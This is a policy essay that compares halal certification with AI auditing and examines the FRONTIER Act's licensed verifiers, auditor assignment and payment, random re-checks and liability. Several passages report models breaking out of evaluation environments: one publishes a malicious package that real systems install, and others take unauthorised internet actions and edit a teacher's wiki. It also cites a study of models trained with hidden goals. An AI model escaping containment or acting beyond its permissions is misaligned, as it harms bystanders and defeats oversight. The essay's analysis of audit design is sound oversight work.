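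These advantages make inconsistent verdicts less harmful than in halal certification, but they apply mainly to AI systems the public can use. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage at Hugging Face. No customer could have tested it, and an auditor that looked only at OpenAI's products would have missed it.

### One outcome for everyone

Even with better observation, some differences between halal certification and AI auditing would remain. Halal certifiers can disagree about stunning indefinitely without harming either side's followers, because each consumer can buy from a certifier who shares their view.

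A government can respect this variety and still punish fraud. Midamar's lawyers thought defining halal should be left to religions, and accused prosecutors of trying to do it. But the owners pleaded guilty to offences that included false statements and misleading labels, and Jalel Aossey, Midamar's president, admitted knowing that claims on the companies' websites were false. The court could hold them to those claims without ruling on whether stunned meat is halal.

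Some AI standards could coexist in the same way. A hospital might choose an auditor that is strict about false medical information, while a games company might care more about whether the model insults its players. If each gets the standard it wants, their auditors can disagree without much harm.

This doesn't work for catastrophic risks. Suppose a strict auditor fails a model because it could help terrorists make a biological weapon, and a lenient one passes it. If 30% of companies follow the strict auditor and refuse to buy, they are in just as much danger as the other 70% from a terrorist who uses the model. As long as one pass is enough for release, the most lenient auditor sets the level of risk for everybody. Inconsistent verdicts are therefore much more harmful here than in halal certification, even if both auditors publish their rules and apply them honestly.

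### Harm to people who buy nothing

The victims of the Midamar fraud were mostly people who bought or ate the meat. Food Safety News' *Halal beef scheme could have millions of potential victims in Asia* (2015) suggested that almost any Muslim in Malaysia or Indonesia might be able to claim victim status under American law. Such victims can at least punish a certifier by avoiding its label. But the halal trade also affects some who buy nothing, notably the animals, whose suffering is part of the dispute over stunning.

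The people affected by the AI incidents were bystanders. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed within about an hour, including one belonging to a security company that the model had not been targeting. According to Nolan, agents that seemed to be OpenAI's made nearly 30 edits to a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher had built. The teacher could not have protected the wiki by choosing a different chatbot.

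The testing can also endanger bystanders. The July break-ins happened during evaluations, with the models' usual safeguards reduced or switched off. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that the UK AI Security Institute reported a similar incident in August, after Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's tests. A halal inspection puts nobody outside the slaughterhouse at risk, but if five auditors each run dangerous tests on the same model, there are five chances for it to act outside the test environment.

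Conflicting verdicts are more harmful when the people at risk are not the customers. Halal buyers who dislike a lenient certifier can buy elsewhere, as the consumer studies suggest some do. A company that wants a cheap and capable model may be happy with a lenient auditor if most of the danger falls on other people.

### A few large clients

A halal certifier with 500 clients of equal size loses 0.2% of its fees when one leaves, so it can afford to fail a butcher. An AI auditor with four equal clients would lose 25%, and one that got most of its income from a single developer might have to close. There seem to be no public figures on how much AI auditors depend on individual developers, but Brundage and colleagues are concerned enough about the danger to call for urgent work on other ways of paying for audits. Donors or a government could pay instead, but the auditor would still need the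 developer's permission to see anything private.

Halal certifiers can also lack independence from their clients. ISA certified products for Midamar and other companies, but the Aossey family owned both ISA and Midamar, which left ISA about as far from independent as an AI auditor could be. However, a halal certifier can usually find other clients, whereas an AI auditor has few to choose from because only a few companies build frontier models.

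Auditors that buy their tests from the same supplier can also share its mistakes. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by one contractor, Irregular, and neither company noticed at the time that the models could reach the internet.

When auditors depend on a few clients, inconsistent verdicts do more harm if developers can drop a strict auditor and advertise a lenient one's approval. But a failing verdict also becomes more informative, because an auditor that risks a quarter of its income by failing a client's model probably has a good reason. Passes from five auditors are less reassuring than they seem if all five need the same developer's business.

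## Rules for a pool of AI auditors

A government that wants private auditors to assess frontier models has to decide who sets the standard, who licenses the auditors, who assigns them to developers, who pays them, who checks their work and what the auditors publish. Halal certifiers and the governments that recognise them have tried several answers to each question, and some would suit AI better than others. The most detailed American plan is the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that would make the largest AI developers hire a licensed auditor, called an independent verification organisation (IVO).

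### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, introduced the bill as H.R. 9925. Three of his five co-sponsors are Democrats, including Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its introduction and referral to two House committees on 23 July 2026. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that another sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to work on the bill in September and, because of the Hugging Face break-in, add rules about containing models.

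Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service, with the full text to follow. The bill is not law. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, and the new version may change any of the July provisions.

The July text covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Only "very large" developers need an IVO. These are companies that, over the previous three years, took in more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI. Companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending need a yearly audit by an outside firm, which does not need a licence.

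The yearly audit checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework, while the IVO checks whether that framework and everything else the developer does to control catastrophic risks are good enough. A developer with a lax framework could pass the yearly audit and still get a bad report from its IVO.

An IVO must report at least every six months, and each report starts a short timetable:

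- The IVO sends the report to the government and the developer at the same time.
- Within 14 days the developer tells the IVO what it has done, or will do, about any problems.
- Within another seven days the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
- Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the government its response and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

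If new information invalidates an earlier favourable finding, the IVO also has seven days to report that. This should help with models that change after an audit, but only if the IVO notices the change.

The bill does not require a model to pass its audit before release, so a developer that disagrees with its IVO can publish the criticism and still release the model or keep it on the market. The Commerce Secretary can suspend a model only if it presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and an IVO that finds such a risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. A provisional suspension lasts up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, which the Secretary can renew. Conflicting verdicts would therefore matter mostly by influencing officials, customers and insurers.

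### One standard, several verdicts

All IVOs would apply the same legal standard. A developer's precautions are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A catastrophe is a single incident in which a model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

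Four honest auditors could apply this standard to the same model and disagree. The figures here are imaginary and cover one year:

| Auditor | Expected benefits | Chance of a catastrophe | Cost of a catastrophe | Expected loss | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $20 billion | 2% | $500 billion | $10 billion | Pass |
| B | $20 billion | 6% | $500 billion | $30 billion | Fail |
| C | $20 billion | 2% | $2 trillion | $40 billion | Fail |
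| D | $5 billion | 2% | $500 billion | $10 billion | Fail |

B thinks a catastrophe is more likely than A does, which is a disagreement over findings. C expects a catastrophe to do more damage than A does. D agrees with A about the danger but counts only benefits that customers could not have got from an older model. That is a disagreement over rules, because the bill does not specify which benefits count.

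Experience would hardly settle the argument between A and B. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, if A is right, and 0.94¹⁰, or 54%, if B is right. Ten such years would be only weak evidence for A, and by then the auditors would be assessing very different models.

The standard also allows a more useful model to be more dangerous. This is defensible, since people accept the risks of surgery for its benefits. But an auditor then has to forecast a product's economic value as well as its dangers, and a specialist in hacking tests may be no better than anyone else at forecasting economic value.

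The IVOs' methods would differ too. An applicant for a licence proposes its own benchmarks, measurements and procedures, and the government decides whether each part of the plan is adequate. This lets auditors change their tests faster than a government can change its regulations. But two approved plans could use different harnesses and thresholds, just as one Gulf accreditor approved halal certifiers on both sides of the dispute about stunning.

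Halal standards suggest that a government should set a common minimum and let auditors add to it. The idea also applies to AI, but a minimum for catastrophic risk has to be strict enough to protect people who never choose an auditor. The bill would let the government write minimum requirements for assessments, which could specify which benefits count, how to value a death and how much computing power a hacking test must have. Those requirements would bring A and D into agreement, but B and C would still have to make their own estimates.

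### Who licenses the auditors

The bill would put a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, in charge of licensing, with 180 days to write the rules. A post on the forum LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, points out that a single line in the definitions creates the position. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, and the July text does not mention Senate confirmation.

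This weakness could delay the whole scheme. A developer's duty to hire an IVO begins a year after the government first licenses one with capacity for a client, or later for a company that has only just become large enough. If the office had too few staff to assess applications, the duty would never begin. Indonesia's halal agency had a similar problem when it made certification compulsory without enough auditors, but its deadlines were calendar dates.

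Malaysia's recognition of foreign halal certifiers shows that a licence can be powerful when a certifier would lose its business without it. The same threat would apply to IVOs, since very large AI developers would be allowed to use only licensed ones. The danger that officials grant or withdraw licences for political or commercial reasons would carry over too. Under the bill, expert panels would advise on both decisions, which should help a little, though the Under Secretary could ignore their advice.

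Congress would also have to decide what happens to state laws. The July bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk audits, related disclosures and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office cites laws in California, New York and Illinois as examples of what this clause targets.

Virginia and Connecticut also legislated in 2026, though neither is among the summary's examples. The effect on any state scheme would depend on whether the scheme creates duties for developers. A state could no longer require its own audits, but it might keep a scheme that only encouraged developers to seek verification. States could still decide which AI systems their own agencies buy, so Connecticut could ask for an extra audit before a state hospital used a model. States have their own interest in the outcome because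 a federal licence would move power to Washington.

One national licence would spare developers from answering to rival accreditors, as halal exporters must, but it would also prevent states from demanding more if the federal office proved weak. Anthropic (2026) argues in a policy framework published in June that Congress should override state laws only if the federal rules are at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures.

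### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under the FRONTIER Act, each very large developer retains an IVO. The July text does not provide for assigning IVOs to developers or rotating them. A developer could study the approved auditors, pick the one whose methods suited it best and keep it as long as both were satisfied. The Under Secretary might try to require rotation through the rules on conflicts of interest, but a developer could argue in court that Congress had left the choice to the industry.

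The reporting rules do prevent one kind of certifier shopping. Because the IVO sends its report to the government and the developer at the same time, the developer cannot collect several verdicts and hide the bad ones. It can still shop before the audit, by choosing one auditor over another, or afterwards, by replacing an IVO it found too critical.

Company audits offer a modest precedent for rotation. American law makes the partner who leads a listed company's audit step aside after five years. The FRONTIER Act adopts the accountants' practice of having a lead partner sign each report, but not the five-year limit.

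OpenAI has likewise proposed that developers hire their own auditors. This would benefit OpenAI, which could decide who sees its secrets and whether to hire them again. A respectable argument for the proposal is that an auditor may handle a model without safeguards, which thieves would want to steal, so the developer has a strong reason to pick an auditor with good security. But a government could set security requirements for a licence and then choose among the auditors that met them.

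Anthropic's framework treats evaluator shopping as a more serious problem. It suggests that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria fixed in advance, such as the rigour of their public reasoning. Highly rated evaluators could then be randomly assigned to developers, "particularly in high-stakes cases". The framework also suggests that evaluators could be paid from government money or a common industry fund.

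| Question | FRONTIER Act, July text | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers need an independent assessment of their risks? | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | More than $500 million a year in AI revenue, or more than $1 billion a year in AI research spending |
| Who chooses the auditor? | The developer | The developer, with random assignment as an option |
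| Who pays? | Presumably the developer | Possibly the government or an industry fund |
| Who can check the auditor? | The government, by ordering another assessment | Government agencies, by rating evaluators |
| Who publishes the findings? | The developer, with redactions | The auditor, in its own review |

Anthropic sells frontier models and already publishes risk reports that METR has reviewed, so rules like these would probably burden it less than they would a competitor starting from nothing. Random assignment is the rule that would burden Anthropic, because it would lose control over who inspects it. The framework recommends outright that developers engage an evaluator, but it presents random assignment only as something agencies "could" do.

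Payment is easier to change than assignment. For the yearly compliance audit, the FRONTIER Act forbids developers from making any payment depend on the result. It does not repeat this ban for IVOs and leaves their conflicts of interest to regulations. A flat fee would not be enough, because halal certifiers mostly charge flat or weight-based fees and a client who dislikes the verdict can still leave the next year.

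The government could collect a levy from developers and pay the auditors itself. Developers should be able to afford this. A company that just qualifies as very large spends about $3.3 billion a year on AI, so even a $20 million audit would add only about 0.6% to its spending. A poultry processor with thin margins may have good financial reasons to resist an expensive certifier, but an AI developer that objects to a thorough audit is more likely to be worried about delay, protecting its secrets or the verdict.

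### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to assign and pay auditors comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes these audits. The state required certain factories to have an outside auditor measure their pollution and report to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, as most halal slaughterhouses choose and pay their certifiers.

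The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 factories over two years. They left 240 in the usual system and randomly selected 233 for a new one, which differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned the auditors at random.
- A central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of measuring properly.
- Independent engineers measured a random sample of the readings again soon afterwards.
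- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The old system was corrupt. Its auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Across all pollutants, the auditors wrongly reported about 29% of readings as within legal limits.

The new system reduced such false reports by about 80%, to roughly 6% of readings. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly in the new one, so it is unlikely that the researchers had simply found more honest people. The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters. Gujarat's regulator later adopted random assignment.

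This is stronger evidence than anything from the halal trade, because factories were chosen at random to get the new system. But the researchers made several changes together, so nobody can tell how much assigning auditors at random would have achieved alone. For example, auditors who knew that an engineer might repeat their measurement the next week had a good reason to be honest, no matter who had hired them.

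Some conditions also differ in AI. Gujarat had hundreds of factories and many auditors who could all use the same instruments. If there were five developers and five IVOs, a random draw would give a developer the same IVO as last time about one time in five, unless the rules forbade it. A new auditor would also have to learn how a developer's computers, records and safeguards work, which might take months. Assigning auditors for two or three years at a time would mean they had to do this less often, without giving the developer any say in whether they were reappointed.

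### Re-checking an AI audit

An engineer in Gujarat could put a probe into the same chimney and compare two numbers. Halal inspectors have an equivalent for pork but not for a spoken prayer. AI audits contain some parts that a second team could repeat cheaply and others that it could not:

| Part of the audit | How someone could check it | What the check would miss |
|---|---|---|
| A score on an automated test | Run the test again on a saved copy of the model | Abilities that a better harness would reveal |
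| The grading of the model's answers | Grade the stored transcripts again | Flaws in the choice of tasks |
| A search for hidden dangers | Give the auditor a model with a planted flaw | Real flaws unlike the planted one |
| The judgement that benefits outweigh risks | Ask another auditor | Mistakes that both auditors make |

Planted flaws are the most promising of these, because the person checking knows the right answer. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tried something similar at Anthropic in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams found it, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's internal workings or training data, did not.

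A government could use such exercises to rate IVOs before assigning them. The exercises would be a better basis for ratings than the rigour of public reasoning, which Anthropic's framework gives as an example, because judging the reasoning could reward an auditor for writing well about weak tests. But an auditor might become good at finding the kind of flaw that examiners plant, and a sophisticated model's real flaws might be subtler.

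So random assignment and central payment should transfer to AI fairly well, but re-checks should transfer only in part. Without re-checks, the first two could lead auditors to put in less effort. An auditor with a guaranteed client and a fixed fee has no reason to please the developer, but it also has little financial reason to work hard.

The FRONTIER Act lets the government order another assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" findings, to check whether a developer has made corrections, or to follow up an incident or a significant change. The order can require either the developer to obtain the assessment or a licensed IVO to prepare it, so the government could apparently bring in a different auditor. But the bill sets no minimum number of repeat assessments. If officials ordered them only after incidents, an IVO could do careless work for years.

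Random checks need not be frequent. Suppose an IVO has one client, reports twice a year, and each report has a 20% chance of being repeated. The chance that at least one of its four reports over two years is repeated is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. Five developers audited on this schedule would require about two repeats a year.

An audit can be repeated only if the evidence still exists. The bill requires developers and IVOs to keep assessment reports and supporting materials for five years, but it does not generally require them to keep the logs of every dangerous test. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. Anthropic found its January incident in old transcripts seven months later, and no auditor could have found it if Anthropic had deleted them.

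### What a careless auditor can lose

Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would have to revoke an IVO's licence on grounds that include submitting a misleading plan, departing from it in important ways, losing independence from the AI industry, using obsolete methods and failing to meet the IVO's other duties. It would also have to do so if a model the IVO had verified did not meet the standard. In that case, the IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make.

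This would punish an auditor for passing a bad model but not for failing a good one, which seems right when mistakes could kill thousands of people. It would also give an IVO a reason to protect itself by recommending a long list of corrections. Developers might then find it hard to pick out the few corrections that matter.

Whether the threat of revocation works depends on how often anyone detects mistakes. An IVO with four equal clients, one of which wants a lenient report, could lose a quarter of its income by refusing and all of it by losing its licence. If it cared only about money, and both losses lasted equally long, it would refuse only if it thought a lenient report carried more than a 25% chance of revocation. Under central payment, refusing would not put that income at risk, because the client could no longer take its money elsewhere.

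Governments may also hesitate to revoke a licence. When the accountancy firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, after the Enron scandal, the number of big international auditors fell from five to four. If only two IVOs had licences, revoking one would leave the other with every client, and the government would have no other IVO to check its work. Malaysia could stop recognising one South African halal certifier more easily because there were others.

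The bill largely protects licensed IVOs from lawsuits. After a catastrophe involving a model that an IVO had assessed, people could sue the IVO only for death or serious physical injury caused by its wilful misconduct. The victim would need clear and convincing evidence of that misconduct, and an IVO that had followed the law and the government's guidance could not be guilty of it. A business that lost $2 billion of property could therefore claim nothing from the IVO, even if the IVO had lied.

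Some protection from liability is reasonable. A small non-profit could not pay for a billion-dollar disaster, and insurers might refuse to cover it, so full liability could leave the market with no auditors. But the bill gives more protection than this requires. A cap on damages, perhaps at several years of the IVO's fees, would keep auditors in business and still make negligence expensive. Under the July text, a court would rarely examine an IVO's work, which makes random re-checks more important.

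### What auditors publish

Halal labels show buyers the verdict but usually not the reasons. An AI auditor can publish both. Two groups have tried to standardise what readers learn about an audit.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI assurance levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. The first covers audits of limited length and access, roughly the best of current practice. Higher levels require more private information and rely less on the company's own statements. At the fourth level, auditors would verify the company's conduct continuously and could detect an attempt to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier developers generally and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible.

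An assurance level measures how rigorous an audit is. If one auditor passes a model at level 1 and another fails it at level 2, a reader has some reason to prefer the second verdict, because the second auditor saw more. The levels would not help a reader choose between two auditors at the same level who have different thresholds for danger. Brundage leads an organisation that promotes frontier AI audits, and a scale with three levels above today's practice supports the case for more auditing.

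AEF-1 is a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators. It sets minimum conditions for a third-party evaluator's independence, access to the system and freedom to be open about what it did. It resembles a halal accreditor's rules for certifiers more than a rule about meat, because it governs the conditions of the work and leaves the verdict to the evaluator, so two evaluators could both comply and still disagree about a model. Established evaluators gain from a standard that forces developers to give them better access. Readers of the assessments gain too, because an auditor that saw only the public product could no longer present its work as a full inspection.

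The FRONTIER Act takes a weaker approach to publication. The developer publishes the report and redacts it, although it must explain the redactions and officials can ask for a review of any that seem excessive. The IVO must describe in the report any important limits on what it could see. Under Anthropic's framework, the evaluator publishes its own review, states whether the redactions were appropriate and identifies any key claims it disputes. It may criticise the developer freely as long as it protects confidential information. Anthropic's rule is better because the developer cannot hide a disagreement in a long document.

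A single verdict agreed by all the auditors is easier to use than a set of published disagreements. The Vienna experiment with halal chicken suggested that shoppers respond more to a logo than to a description, and most people will not read two technical reports before choosing a chatbot. Publishing disagreements also lets a developer quote whichever auditor gave the more favorable verdict.

But a single verdict can hide the most useful information. Suppose three auditors report a 1%, a 1% and a 20% chance of a serious failure. The average, about 7%, matches none of their estimates. The third auditor may have made a mistake or may have found something the others missed, and readers would need to see its reasons to tell which. Auditors required to agree might also drop their unusual findings to avoid an argument.

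The case for publishing conflicting reports is stronger for AI audits than for halal certification because the insurers, large customers and regulators who would use the audits, unlike halal shoppers, employ specialists who can read a report and ask questions. The public needs a simple answer, but a government can give one after reading the conflicting reports, as a court can issue one judgment with dissenting opinions attached.

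Auditors could make their reports much easier to compare by giving the harness, the computing budget, the access they had and the threshold they used, as well as the date and model version. They could also compare code before publishing a disagreement, as the American, British and Singaporean institutes did in their joint test. Competing firms may refuse, so a government that licensed them would probably have to require it.

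### Competing auditors or one public evaluator

Fathom, which Andrew Freedman runs, has argued for competing private verifiers. It welcomed the FRONTIER Act as the most complete federal framework yet for independent verification (Fathom, 2026). Its support is unsurprising, since the bill would make Fathom's central policy idea national law.

Hadfield and Clark (2023) set out the theory in *Regulatory Markets*. The government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators that can achieve them. Companies must buy the services of one of these regulators, and the regulators compete to find better and cheaper methods. They hope private firms can hire AI experts and develop tests faster than a government department. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which would be one of the regulators' customers.

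The kosher agencies show that competition can work when customers want a trusted label and somebody notices mistakes. Competition among AI auditors could produce better tests of medical accuracy, which hospitals will pay for. Few customers have a reason to pay for stricter tests of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, so the government would have to reward those.

A public evaluator has no clients to please. It can use secret information about weapons that a private firm may never see, and it can apply one method to every developer. The Chilean data on vehicle inspections also support having a single inspector. Anthropic's framework allows for a government evaluator that would eventually supplement or even replace private ones.

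However, if a public monopoly's standard test misses a flaw, every developer's models can pass with that flaw. A public monopoly is also exposed to political pressure. Indonesia postponed much of its halal mandate the day before the deadline, and an American government that wanted to stay ahead of China might press its evaluator to hurry. The FRONTIER Act's licensing office would sit in the Commerce Department, whose job includes promoting American business. Governments also pay less than AI companies, so a public evaluator could struggle to hire the people it needs.

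Indonesia's spot checks on certified sweets suggest a way to combine the two. In an American version, private auditors could compete for government assignments, while a public evaluator repeated a random share of their tests and did the work that needed secret information. This resembles the Chilean researchers' advice to make inspection firms compete for a government contract instead of for drivers. Auditors would then win work by finding planted flaws and passing re-checks, and would gain nothing by pleasing developers.

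Congress has not decided between public and private evaluation. On the day Trahan released her updated summary, three other members published their own outline, announced in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

Even a combined system needs someone to make the final decision when the public evaluator and a private auditor disagree. The text before the U.S. House of Representatives gives that decision to the Commerce Secretary for an imminent catastrophe. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but does not need the Under Secretary's agreement. The text names no one to decide any lesser disagreement, and the developer may keep selling the model while the disagreement continues.
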